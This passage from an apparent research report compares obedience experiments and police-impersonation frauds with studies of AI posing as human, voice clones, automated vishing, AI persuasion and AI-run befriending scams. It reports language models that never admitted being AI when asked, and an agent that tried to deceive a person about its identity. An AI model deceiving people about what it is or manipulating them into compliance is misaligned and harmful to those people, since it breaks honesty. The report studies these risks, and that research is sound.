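If a real doctor had ordered the same dose in the hospital experiments, a call-back check would have confirmed his identity and the patient would still have been in danger. Rank and Jacobson's nurses protected their patient by judging the order itself, much as Jason Bradley may have done in Mount Washington when he called the situation unacceptable.

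### How closely the experiments match the hoax calls

| | Hofling | Rank and Jacobson | Bullée and colleagues | Hoax calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of the task | Routine task, unknown drug | Routine task, familiar drug | Installing software, an ordinary task | Searching a coworker, not a normal duty |
| Access to colleagues | Little, on a night shift | Free to consult | Probably good, in a university building | Varied, often in the building |
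| Ease of a call-back check | Difficult, with a stranger in a hurry | Easier, with a doctor they knew | Probably easy, but the caller stayed on the line | Possible, but the caller stayed on the line |
| Severity of the act | Twice the maximum dose | Overdose of Valium | Risk to the listener's own computer | Detention, strip search, sometimes sexual assault |
| Complied | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 | 12 of 26 without a remembered warning | Unknown |

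Hofling's experiment is a good model for the opening minutes of a hoax call. A stranger claimed a role that the listener had learned to respect at work, asked for something that seemed close to normal, and offered to handle the formalities. Restaurant staff who had learned to cooperate with the police were in much the same position when a supposed officer asked them to keep an employee in the office. High compliance with that first order would not be surprising.

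Once the search reached clothing, the managers were more like Rank and Jacobson's nurses. They needed no specialist knowledge to see that the employee was distressed, and many had colleagues within reach. So about 11 per cent is a better guess than 95 per cent for compliance with the search itself. It is also close to the 12 per cent estimate from Milgram's conditions, but both figures are so uncertain that they may agree by coincidence. The hoax caller could also threaten people with arrest, which might have pushed compliance well above both figures.

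Hofling's trials lasted ten minutes at most, and no researcher could ethically put people through hours of escalating abuse to see how many would continue. The experiments therefore provide some evidence of how many people obey a first order, but very little of how many of those obey the next. If, for example, 95 per cent of managers accepted the first order, and 90 per cent of those still complying accepted each of ten further orders, only about a third would reach the end. The share would be higher if having obeyed once made people more likely to obey again, and it could be close to zero if the sight of a frightened coworker made them stop.

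## Police-impersonation fraud since 2004

Since 2004, criminals posing as police have kept people under orders for days, weeks and in at least one case months, far longer than an ethics board would allow in an experiment. People still obey despite repeated government warnings. The schemes most relevant to the hoax calls are "digital arrest" in India and the "virtual kidnapping" of Chinese students abroad. Neither is a hoax call in the strict sense, because the person who takes the call usually suffers most of the harm, but some of the students also acted against their own families.

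### Digital arrest in India

In a digital arrest, scammers posing as police accuse someone of a serious crime and keep them on a video call until they hand over money. Mint's *Digital arrest scams cost Indians ₹4,000 crore since 2022* (2026) points out that Indian law has no such procedure. Hindustan Times' *Digital arrests* (2026) describes the usual sequence. The first caller claims to work for the police, customs or a federal agency. The call then moves to video, where supposed officers display forged warrants in what looks like a police station. They accuse the listener of a crime such as money laundering or terrorism. They then "arrest" the listener by ordering them to stay on the line and transfer money for "verification".

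Each step prepares the victim for the next. Someone who fears prison wants badly to clear their name, and paying seems to be a way to do it. The order to stay on the line keeps the victim from talking to anyone who might call the story absurd.

The case that brought the fraud before India's Supreme Court involved an elderly couple from Ambala, Haryana. Between 1 and 16 September 2025, according to Agarwal (2025), in *SC flags rising digital arrest scams*, people posing as investigators and judicial officials contacted them by WhatsApp and video and threatened them with forged Supreme Court orders. The couple paid 10.5 million rupees, or roughly $120,000, according to National Herald's *Supreme Court 'shocked' at scale of digital arrest scams, vows tough action*. Agarwal gives 15 million. The difference may be due to a misplaced zero, since the sums are 1.05 and 1.5 crore (a crore is ten million).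 The wife, who was 73, then wrote to the Chief Justice, and the court opened proceedings in October. She had correctly believed that the Supreme Court could give her orders, but these orders came from impostors.

Ignorance of the law cannot explain every case. Hindustan Times reported that a 73-year-old advocate who practised at the Supreme Court lost more than 30 million rupees to a similar fraud. Her case alone doesn't show how lawyers in general would respond, but it weakens the claim that only ignorant people obey, which Sheriff Joseph Arpaio made about the restaurant managers.

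### The virtual kidnapping of students

Virtual kidnapping usually begins with a similar accusation, but the victims are young people living far from home. Scammers posing as Chinese police persuade a student to cut off contact with friends and family, and eventually to hide and pose as a kidnapping victim. The scammers then demand a ransom from the parents.

MGR Online's *จัดฉากลักพาตัวในไทย! แก๊งคอลฯ ปลอม ตร.จีน หลอก นศ.ในฮ่องกง* (2026), a Thai account of reporting by the South China Morning Post, describes a 2026 case involving a 21-year-old woman studying in Hong Kong. Men in Chinese police uniforms accused her by video of money laundering, made her sign a confidentiality agreement and monitored her in real time. On their orders, she told her family that she needed HK$1.4 million for a master's degree. Once the money had arrived, they sent her to Bangkok to "cooperate with the investigation".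 Alone in a hotel there, she staged evidence of an attack and filmed herself in tears, and her family received a demand for another HK$3 million.

Her father went to the Hong Kong police. Thai officers traced her through security cameras and found that nobody had been holding her. According to MGR Online, she did not realise the police on the screen were impostors until her father came to Thailand to look for her.

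The Thaiger's *Virtual kidnapping scam targets Chinese student in Thailand* gives a different version of the first payment, in which the fraudsters posed as an education agency and asked the father for the money themselves. The two versions therefore differ on how much the student did to deceive him at that stage, but in both she later staged the abduction.

A student's account helps explain how anyone gets that far. 郑 (2026) interviewed a graduate student, called Xiao Zhang in the Chinese state-media report *法治在线丨警惕！专盯留学生的“冒充公检法”诈骗*. A supposed telephone company told him that a SIM card in his name had sent thousands of nuisance messages. He thought this was a mistake. The company agreed that it might be, suggested he report it to the Shanghai police, and gave him a number.

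Xiao Zhang probably felt that he was checking the story when he rang the number, but it came from the people he needed to check, so the call confirmed nothing. FTC (2025), a report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, describes a similar case from 2024. An older American received an email supposedly from the agency, rang the number in it and wired $75,000. A person who has already made one reassuring call may see little need for a proper call-back check.

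The false officers then spent three or four hours taking a statement from Xiao Zhang. They said that a victim of the crime had killed himself and that they would have to arrest Xiao Zhang at once. They then offered to let him stay abroad while they investigated. For about two weeks they asked only for his cooperation. He said he had no doubts left by the time someone mentioned bail money.

The man gave this account in hindsight and had some reason to stress how convincing the fraud was. The report was also written to warn other students, which favours a dramatic case. But the delay before any request for money is a concrete detail, and it fits the idea that small early steps made the later ones easier. The delay also removed the most familiar warning sign, because people who know that fraudsters want money may relax when a stranger doesn't ask for any.

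### What secrecy and constant contact add

The false officers told Xiao Zhang that he would get three to seven years in prison if he told anyone about the case. He believed that consulting his parents would be a crime and would get them into trouble too, so the more firmly he believed in the investigation, the more dangerous it seemed to check whether it was real. Donna Summers, by contrast, could have called her store manager in Mount Washington without thinking that she was breaking the law.

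Isolation also keeps victims from hearing other people's doubts. In Mount Washington, Jason Bradley and Thomas Simms heard the caller's orders and objected to them, but a student alone in a rented room has nobody there to object. The fraudsters seem to understand this. In January 2026, according to CityNews' *Man wanted in fake kidnapping, ransom scam in York Region* (2026), callers told a youth near Toronto to avoid the Canadian police and stop speaking to his family. A man then took him to a "safe house", actually a holiday rental, where the youth stayed for two days.

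Constant contact by camera also makes it much harder for victims to only pretend to obey, as some of Milgram's participants did when the experimenter could not see them. CBS News' *Scammers impersonating Chinese police officers targeting foreign students in Philadelphia, FBI says* (2026) reports that fraudsters pressed students there to accept round-the-clock video and audio monitoring.

The contact does not have to be continuous, though. Xiao Zhang reported four times a day but did not call a real police station in the hours between, apparently because the fake officers had told him they could see whatever he typed or searched for on any device. Schneier and Raghavan's account of confidence tricks, in which a long exchange wears down the victim's judgment, fits the two weeks as a whole better than it fits those hours alone. People with time to think can still fail to question a story if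 they believe someone is watching them.

Fear of arrest is the motive victims mention most readily. FTC staff telephone older adults who have lost money to people posing as the agency. In the FTC's summary of these calls, many said they were more likely to comply because they believed the caller was from a federal agency or the police. Threats of legal action made them act before they had time to think or consult anyone. Their answers support both parts of step 2 of the inference to AI, that victims believed the caller and that his supposed office made them more likely to comply, but they don't show how much of the effect came from the office and how much from the threat. Xiao Zhang was under other pressure besides fear. One of the false officers blamed himself for the supposed suicide and urged Xiao Zhang to speak up if he felt low, and Xiao Zhang thought the man was conscientious.

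Fraudsters use these pressures together, and no study has varied them one at a time. The fraudsters also use uniforms, stage sets and forged papers, which the hoax caller lacked. Digital arrests are therefore better evidence of the combined effect than of how people respond to a voice alone.

### How relatives, police and banks stepped in

The best-documented student cases ended when relatives intervened. Centrum.cz's *Rodiče dostali od syna krátké video, že je v bezpečí* (2026), a Czech summary of Thai reporting, describes a first-year student in Sydney who spent two months following the orders of someone posing as a Chinese policeman, with his camera on day and night, and then flew to Thailand. In November 2026 he sent his parents a short video saying that he was safe, but it sounded to them as if someone was dictating his words. After a ransom demand, they went to the police in China,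 and Thai officers reached his hotel within half an hour of receiving the request for help.

The parents, like Simms in Mount Washington, were new to the story. But the ransom demand brings parents and police into a virtual kidnapping, so recorded cases will nearly always end with their involvement. A student who hung up on the first day, or worked out the truth in the second week, would seldom make the news.

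Banks can sometimes freeze the money after the victim has obeyed. The American who wired $75,000 quickly realised the mistake and told the real FTC, which passed the report to an FBI team, and the team got the receiving bank to freeze the full amount. According to the FTC, the team tried to stop payments in 2,651 fraud cases of all kinds in 2024 and froze $469 million of the $651.5 million involved. But a freeze depends on someone reporting the fraud before the money has moved on, and a victim who still trusts the supposed officer will not report it.

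FTC staff phone people who seem to be in the middle of an impersonation fraud, but the FTC admits that it can be hard to convince them that its staff are genuine and the earlier callers were not. Their doubt is in a sense sensible, because the real official is also a stranger on the phone. By the time the FTC calls, the impostor has had several days to win their trust.

### Complaints, losses and people contacted

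Official figures show that this kind of fraud remains common. The Indian figures below come from Hindustan Times' *21,900 digital arrest complaints registered till Sept* (2026) and the Hong Kong figures from MGR Online. For the United States, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 2025, MeriTalk (2026) gives the FBI's figures for 2024, and FTC (2026) gives the agency's loss figures.

| What the agency counts | Period | Complaints | Reported losses |
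|---|---|---|---|
| Digital arrest, India | 2024 | 123,672 | 19.35 billion rupees |
| Digital arrest, India | 2025 | 58,239 | 12.11 billion rupees |
| Digital arrest, India | January to August 2026 | Over 21,900 | Over 6.47 billion rupees |
| False mainland Chinese officials, Hong Kong | January to March 2026 | 164 | HK$289 million |
| Government impersonation, FBI | 2024 | 17,367 | $406 million |
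| Government impersonation, FBI | 2025 | 32,424 | $798 million |
| Government impersonation, FTC | 2024 | Unclear | $789 million |
| Government impersonation, FTC | 2025 | 40 per cent more than in 2024 | About $920 million |

The FTC's and FBI's totals overlap because the FTC's database includes some of the FBI's complaints, so adding them would count some complaints twice. The Hong Kong cases include the 42 students in *Scammers posing as police dupe 42 mainland students in Hong Kong* (Lo, 2026). Most of these students lost money without staging anything.

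It is unclear from the trends whether publicity reduces this fraud. After heavy press coverage and the Supreme Court's intervention, monthly complaints in India have fallen to about a quarter of their 2024 rate in 2026. Over the same period, the average loss per complaint nearly doubled, from about 156,000 to 295,000 rupees. Publicity may have protected people who would have lost small sums while the fraudsters concentrated on richer victims, or people with small losses may have stopped complaining. American complaints rose sharply, but FTC (2026) attributes part of the increase to text messages about unpaid road tolls, and paying a false toll to avoid a late fee is weak evidence of obedience to police.

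The FTC received about a million reports of impostors of every kind in 2025, including false banks and false relatives. According to Quartz (2026), roughly four in five of the people who reported had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700. The share of reporters who lost money does not measure the share of people contacted who complied, because most people who get a clumsy text message delete it and tell nobody, and most people who lose money don't tell the government either. The FTC cites surveys in which only 4.8 per cent of fraud victims had reported to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation.

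If the roughly 200,000 reports with a loss represent 5 per cent of the people who lost money, then four million people complied. The compliance rate would be 4 per cent if fraudsters contacted 100 million people and 40 per cent if they contacted 10 million. Like police files on the hoax calls, fraud statistics leave out most of the failures, but they also leave out most of the successes.

In 2017, researchers at Arizona State University tested how often people comply with phone scams by sending recorded calls to 3,000 staff telephone numbers. About 3 per cent of the 1,800 people assigned calls threatening a lawsuit from the tax authority entered digits when the recording asked for part of their Social Security number. Most calls reached voicemail, so the rate among people who listened was higher, though some respondents may have entered false digits. Most recipients of the tax calls who completed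 a survey afterwards already knew that the tax authority does not ring people like this, according to ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019). This is modest support for publicity, since only a few dozen people answered the survey.

Some other frauds also take more money than impersonating officials does. In the FBI's figures, investment fraud cost Americans $8.6 billion in 2025, nearly eleven times as much as government impersonation. According to the FTC, people reported losing slightly more to fake businesses than to fake officials. Losses depend on how many people the fraudsters approach and how rich those people are, so these figures don't show which fraud is most persuasive. Still, anyone who thinks authority is uniquely good at producing compliance has to explain why fraudsters who claim no authority take so much of the money.

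### Harming oneself and harming somebody else

A digital-arrest victim obeys a false policeman, as Donna Summers did, but is in a position much closer to that of Louise Ogborn, the employee Summers searched. Ogborn and the victim were both suspects who faced arrest, had lost contact with anyone who could help, and hoped that cooperation would clear them. The important difference is that Ogborn had managers and a guard in the room with her, while the couple in Ambala could presumably have walked out. If the couple's account is right, threats made over a screen can hold a suspect for two weeks without anyone present to enforce the orders.

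The fraud cases are therefore good evidence that suspects submit to remote authority, but much weaker evidence about intermediaries. A suspect who pays has the obvious selfish motive of staying out of prison. Summers was not under suspicion, and she carried out the orders on someone else. Fear can explain her conduct only if she thought that refusing would get her into trouble.

On the other hand, fraud victims have more to lose than the managers did, and some still obey. If the risk of a large personal loss doesn't make some people check who is calling, the strangeness of an order may not either.

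The student cases were partly hoax calls, because the callers also ordered both students to act against a third party, their parents. The woman in Bangkok harmed herself, but she also sent her parents a film that must have terrified them. The false officers advised Xiao Zhang to get the bail money from his parents with an invented story about an exchange programme. Both students may have thought they were sparing their parents something worse, much as Summers could think that the office search would spare Ogborn an arrest.

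None of the victims in these cases detained, injured or undressed another person. This doesn't settle whether people are less willing to do so, because a fraudster who wants money has little reason to order such acts. Official figures wouldn't show it either, because the FBI sorts complaints by type of crime and adds up the losses. It has no category for people who hurt someone on a false official's instructions, and a strip search causes no loss that the bureau would record.

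The parents were also far away. Doliński and Grzyb's laboratory participants obeyed less often when the person receiving the shocks sat beside them. The student in Bangkok did not have to watch her father open the film, whereas the restaurant managers had their victim in front of them throughout.

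## Experiments with AI posing as a person

The hoax calls can predict something about AI only if a machine can pass for a human and get people to do what it tells them, as the caller did. Researchers have tested both abilities, usually in separate experiments, and have much better evidence on the first.

### Telling a machine from a person in text

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each judge wrote to both partners at once for up to five minutes and then decided which was human. Over 1,023 games, the most successful program was GPT-4.5, a language model made by OpenAI, which judges picked over the real person in 73 per cent of its games.

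GPT-4.5 did well at passing as a person only when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without that character, judges picked it as the human in 36 per cent of games. The character has no authority over anyone, so the result doesn't show that the model could pass as a policeman. An official might be easier to play, since people expect officials to be formal and a little stiff, but the experiment did not test this.

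The judges had an advantage over a restaurant manager, because they knew that one partner was a machine and their only task was to identify it. Frequent chatbot users were not consistently better at this. The judges who did best said something bizarre to see how the partner would react, or tried to override the program's instructions. Few judges tried either, and someone who thinks they are talking to the police is even less likely to.

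The 73 per cent figure comes from comparing GPT-4.5 with another person, so it does not mean that 73 per cent of people would take GPT-4.5 for a human if they met it alone. In an earlier experiment with single partners, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) found that judges took GPT-4, an older model, for a human in 54 per cent of conversations and real humans for humans in only 67 per cent. Judges looking for machines evidently mistake many real people for them, and someone answering an ordinary message is probably less suspicious of both.

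Asking a caller outright whether he is a machine doesn't help, because his denial is no more reliable than his claim to be a policeman. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) set up three commercial models to play a human character and asked each one five versions of the question "are you an AI?", 20 times per version. None of the models admitted it in 300 attempts.

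### Synthetic voices and voice clones

A synthetic voice can make a listener believe that a human is speaking, or that a particular person is. The hoax caller only needed to sound human, because the managers had never heard the supposed officer before. Imitating a particular person could have helped him in Mount Washington, where he claimed to have the store manager on another line but could not let Donna Summers hear the manager's voice.

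Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested listeners with voice clones of 220 speakers. In one test, they played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said "same person" about 80 per cent of the time. They seldom said this about two different people, even when the researchers had chosen voices that sounded alike.

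Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They mistook 39 per cent of the clones for real people and about a third of the real voices for AI. The clones were therefore better at sounding like a particular person than at sounding human to someone listening for a machine. Suspicion may partly explain the difference, because the researchers had not told the first group that any of the voices might be synthetic.

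The listeners were strangers to the speakers and knew each voice only from another short clip. A sister or close colleague might notice more. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners judged the longer ones more accurately, so a long call might make a clone easier to detect.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could tell synthetic voices from human ones in the openings of scam calls. The synthetic voices were generic rather than cloned. Twenty-two people judged 16 clips, half of them synthetic, and were right 37.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most listeners mistook six of the eight synthetic clips for human and five of the eight human clips for synthetic.

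The listeners had listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "ums" into the scripts for the human and synthetic voices. The human speakers were also reading aloud, which can make anyone sound artificial. With only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, the score may reflect quirks of those four voices. The experiment is good evidence that hesitation is no longer a sign of a human speaker, but it can't provide a reliable detection rate.

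Recorded clips also don't test the hardest part of a call for a machine, which is replying at the right moment. Testing that requires a live conversation.

### Requests from an automated caller

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* describes a live test from 2024. Researchers in Lisbon built ViKing, a system that combined a language model with speech recognition and a synthetic voice, and had it telephone people without a human operator. The 240 participants each played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls. They knew they were in a study and had all agreed in advance to research involving deception. The researchers did not tell them that the callers were machines or that one of the three callers sought confidential information.

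That caller asked for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number, all fictitious. In total, 124 participants, or 52 per cent, gave the information. The rate depended heavily on what the researchers had told participants beforehand. Among those told only to act professionally, 46 of 60 complied. Among those warned minutes earlier that the company had already suffered attacks by telephone and that its staff had to protect its information, 20 of 60 still complied. This warning was much more recent than the leaflets at Twente.

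Role-play probably inflated these rates, because the participants had no real secrets to lose and their job was to help callers. Only about 3 per cent of staff responded to the recorded tax threats at Arizona State University, although a recording, unlike ViKing, cannot answer questions.

Based on the paper's count of failed calls, 49 of the 80 people asked for the chief executive's number gave it, 40 of 80 gave their Social Security number and 35 of 80 gave their password. The caller asking for the chief executive's number posed as the head of a partner company, who had no authority over the secretary. The other two posed as colleagues from human resources and computer support. The outsider succeeded most often, but should have done worst if people complied mainly because of the caller's position within the company.

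This is only a hint, because a telephone number is less sensitive than a password, and ViKing often interrupted people who were spelling out a password. Of the three requests, only the one for the number made the secretary an intermediary, since any harm would have fallen on the chief executive. But an unwanted phone call is much less harmful than a strip search.

Many participants may not have believed that the caller was human. After the researchers revealed that the callers were machines, 82 per cent of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Some mentioned slow replies and being interrupted.

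If those answers are accurate, 197 people recognised the machine early and 43 did not. Even if all 43 gave the information, at least 81 of the 124 who complied must have recognised it. That would count against the idea that an AI has to pass as human before people will do what it asks. But the answers may be wrong, because people who have just learned the truth tend to remember having known it all along. Some may also have recognised the machine only in one of the other two calls.

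Of the 116 people who withheld the information, 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or suggesting an email to the company's general address. The system then hung up. Like a call-back check, putting the caller off meant the secretary did not need to decide whether the caller was genuine.

The scam calls lasted less than two minutes on average, and the longer ones were less likely to succeed. This is weak evidence against Schneier and Raghavan's idea that long exchanges wear people down. Resisting a caller takes time, so refusals may have made the calls longer, and calls this short are a poor test of what happens after two hours.

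A scam call cost the researchers about $0.39. The cost per success ranged from $0.50 when participants had received no warning to $1.16 when they had received the strongest one. If only 1 per cent of calls worked, the cost per success would be about $39. At the same rate per second, a call of three and a half hours, like the one to Mount Washington, would cost roughly $45. Even at these 2024 prices, money would hardly limit someone who wanted to be as persistent as the hoax caller.

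The voice-phishing experiment in which AI callers did about as well as human scammers found 16.5 per cent compliance. That figure is not comparable with ViKing's 52 per cent, which counts only people who gave something away.

### A week of messages from a false friend

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an undisclosed AI could get people to comply by first building a relationship with them. They were studying scams in which criminals befriend people online over weeks before asking them to invest. Their figures match those of the text experiment that WIRED reported, so the two are almost certainly the same experiment.

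Gressel and colleagues told 22 people, most of them connected with a university, that they were studying how relationships form online. Each participant messaged two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One partner was a member of the university's staff with six hours of training, and the other was an AI that sent short messages with typing errors and realistic delays. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46 per cent) agreed when the AI asked, and about four (18 per cent) agreed when the human asked.

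The researchers call this "task obedience", but in this report's terms it is compliance. The friendship seems to have felt real enough to the participants. They sent the AI 70 to 80 per cent of their messages and rated it higher for trust, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

The evidence for a difference in compliance is weaker than the evidence for a difference in trust. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle, and some participants may have preferred the productivity app. The numbers are also small, and a gap of ten to four would arise by chance between 3 and 18 per cent of the time, depending on how many participants agreed to both requests. Real scammers have more practice and stronger motives than the human partners, who were doing the job as part of their ordinary work.

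Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since few participants had voiced doubts during the week and nearly all of those who did decided that the partner was human after all. Hindsight can explain why participants thought the answer had been obvious, but it can't fully explain why they were right, because guesses would have been correct only about half the time. The participants had apparently noticed real clues and explained them away. One had asked the AI whether it was using AI to write its answers, and accepted its explanation that it was typing between work projects.

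This failure is closer to that of the managers, who had plenty of signs that something was wrong but had not considered whether the caller was an impostor, than to that of the Turing-test judges, who looked for the machine and chose wrongly. Better detection skills would not have helped people who weren't looking for deception.

### Persuasion and obedience

The largest experiments on AI influence concern persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 6,923 people who held typed conversations with either an AI or a human trying to change their minds. The human persuaders included professional fundraisers and 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. On British policy questions, the AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did.

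In a separate experiment, participants talked to Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had worked for Save the Children. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. The claim that AI is more than three times as effective as professionals comes from this result.

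That ratio reflects the size of gifts as well as the compliance rate. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers, and much of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. The sums were also tiny. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect on giving from either the AI or the fundraisers.

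The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human or ask what they thought it was. But in the opinion experiments, the AI did little to imitate a person. It produced messages of nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words.

When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, participants rated it as more human, but its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. An AI posing as a policeman on the telephone would face a similar limit, because a listener cannot take in 300 words in a second. These results are therefore only weak evidence that an AI caller would be more persuasive than the hoax caller was.

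Persuasion also differs from obedience in that it works by giving reasons the listener comes to agree with. Someone who obeys an order may follow it while thinking it is a bad idea, as many of Milgram's participants seem to have done. Hofling's nurses needed no argument for giving the drug beyond the doctor's instruction. Someone who has read an AI's case for a charity can keep the pound without offending an authority or risking arrest.

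Still, the hoax caller did have to persuade the managers that he was a police officer. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the claims in the conversations and found that false ones were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Whether participants thought a partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how much of what it told them was false. People who can't tell when a stranger is inventing facts about immigration may also struggle to tell when he invents a badge number, although a claim about identity is easier to check.

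### When people know it is an AI

An AI's ability to pass as human would matter less if people readily did what a disclosed AI told them. Disclosure may make little difference to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. This is the most direct kind of comparison, because only the label changes. But the result may not carry over to obedience, because the force of an order, unlike the quality of an argument, depends on who gives it.

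Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, studied something closer to social pressure. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. A second group answered on a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answers. Two more groups heard answers in a robotic voice. They believed the answers came from an autonomous AI, but a hidden researcher was playing recordings. In one of these groups, the voice also briefly explained each choice. Most of the scripted answers went against what people normally consider right.

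On the paper's scale, where a lower score means more conformity, the average was 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not. The difference between the actors and the AI that gave reasons was not statistically significant, and the paper treats the two as having similar influence. With about 40 people in each group, however, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3, and a difference of 0.3 would be about as large as the effect of adding reasons. The scale is also hard to interpret because the paper takes its reference answers from the control group, whose views the scripted answers were supposed to contradict.

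Participants gave their answers aloud and also wrote them privately on a form. With the actors, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with less than 3 per cent in either AI group. People were going along with the actors in public while privately disagreeing. With the AI, they said what they thought, and its reasons seem to have changed some people's minds.

A participant who had heard the AI give no reasons explained why it was easy to ignore: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." The hoax caller relied on this kind of fear, since he could threaten people with arrest. A disclosed AI might struggle to make such a threat credible unless people believed real officers were behind it. An undisclosed AI wouldn't have this problem, because people would think they were dealing with a person who could judge or punish them. If so, hiding that the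 caller is an AI would matter more for obedience than it does for persuasion.

The experiment cannot confirm this because its groups differed in much more than the label. Six people on a screen create pressure through their number, faces and human voices, all of which a single robotic voice lacks. A fair comparison would use the same voice, words and number of speakers for everyone, and tell only some participants that they were hearing an AI.

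Experiments with robots offer some further evidence, although a robot is plainly a machine and is usually in the room rather than remote. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) summarises several earlier experiments. Cormier and colleagues found that people doing a tedious computer task protested more to a robot than to a human experimenter. Jois and Wagner found less compliance when a robot administered punishments, and suggested that people may not accept its authority to punish. Agrawal and Williams found that people complied more often with a robot security guard when they perceived it as more human-like.

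These results suggest that a machine starts with less authority than a person and gains some by seeming human. But people who protest may still obey, as many of Milgram's participants did. Other experiments in the same summary point the other way. Hou and colleagues found that people working with a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever had authority. People might therefore obey a disclosed AI if an employer or a police force had visibly put it in charge, which is not the case when a stranger calls.

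### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments had an undisclosed AI order someone to do serious harm to a third person. The table shows how far the main ones were from doing so.

| Experiment | What the AI did | Whether people knew it was an AI | Who stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* | Asked a pretend secretary for confidential details | Not told, but most said later that they had noticed | Nobody, as the details were invented |
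| Gressel and colleagues | Asked an online friend to install an app | No | Nobody, as the app was harmless |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Made the case for giving up to £1 to charity | Not told and not asked | The donor |
| Venerina and colleagues | Gave its answers to moral dilemmas | Yes, though a researcher was playing recordings | Nobody, as the cases were hypothetical |

Compliance with a harmless request is a poor predictor of compliance with a cruel one. Like Hofling's result, the rates of 46 and 52 per cent may be relevant to the opening minutes of a hoax call, but they are almost no help in estimating how many people would continue once the AI told them to search a frightened colleague.

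Researchers could fill some of the gap without repeating the caller's orders. They could rerun Doliński and Grzyb's experiment with a synthetic voice in place of the absent experimenter's, keep the words the same, and tell half the participants that the voice was an AI. This would isolate the effect of disclosure on obedience, but only among people who, like Milgram's volunteers, already had reason to trust the laboratory.

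## AI impersonation and deception by AI agents outside the laboratory

Since 2024, criminals have used synthetic voices and faces to get people to transfer tens of millions of dollars. Humans chose the targets and planned the deception, and used AI to sound or look like somebody else. An AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one, can also deceive people about who it is. The criminal cases show how people respond to a fake voice, but not whether an AI would attempt such a deception by itself. The clearest evidence on that question comes from British tests in July 2026, in which an agent tried to fool a person this way and the person refused.

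### Criminals with cloned voices

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer. According to SC Media's *Deepfake video conference convinces employee to send $25M to scammers*, he suspected phishing until he joined a video conference and saw what appeared to be the financial officer and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake, but he followed their instructions to carry out a secret transaction and sent about $25.6 million in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud a week after the first contact, when he got in touch with headquarters.

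AI played a limited role in this case. Baron Chan, a Hong Kong police superintendent, explained in TRT World's *Deepfake impersonators scam multinational firm into paying millions* that the criminals had recorded the videos in advance and that the fake colleagues never conversed with the victim. The hoax caller, by contrast, had to answer managers' questions, sometimes for hours. The employee had already become suspicious, but seeing people he knew seems to have reassured him. The criminals also approached two or three of his colleagues, but the police did not disclose how those colleagues responded.

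Other impostors have posed as government officials. In May 2025, the FBI (2025) warned that impostors were sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. By December, the bureau had traced such messages back to 2023 (*Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, 2025). The impostors asked for authentication codes, copies of passports, money transfers and introductions to the target's associates. A target who makes such an introduction becomes an unwitting intermediary, exposing the associate to the impostor. Neither warning gives the number of people who complied. One impostor used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio. In a cable quoted by Fortune (2025), the State Department saw no direct cyber threat to itself but warned that information could leak if the impostor's targets were deceived.

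In 2025, criminals imitating an Italian minister's voice persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, though he later got the money back. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) mentions his case alongside a much larger fraud at Fideuram, the private bank of the Intesa Sanpaolo group. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the group's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Someone claiming to be a senior partner at a law firm then phoned to confirm it. Molesini told his finance department to make the transfers, which totalled €95 million. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted other banks and the authorities, who helped it recover about €53 million.

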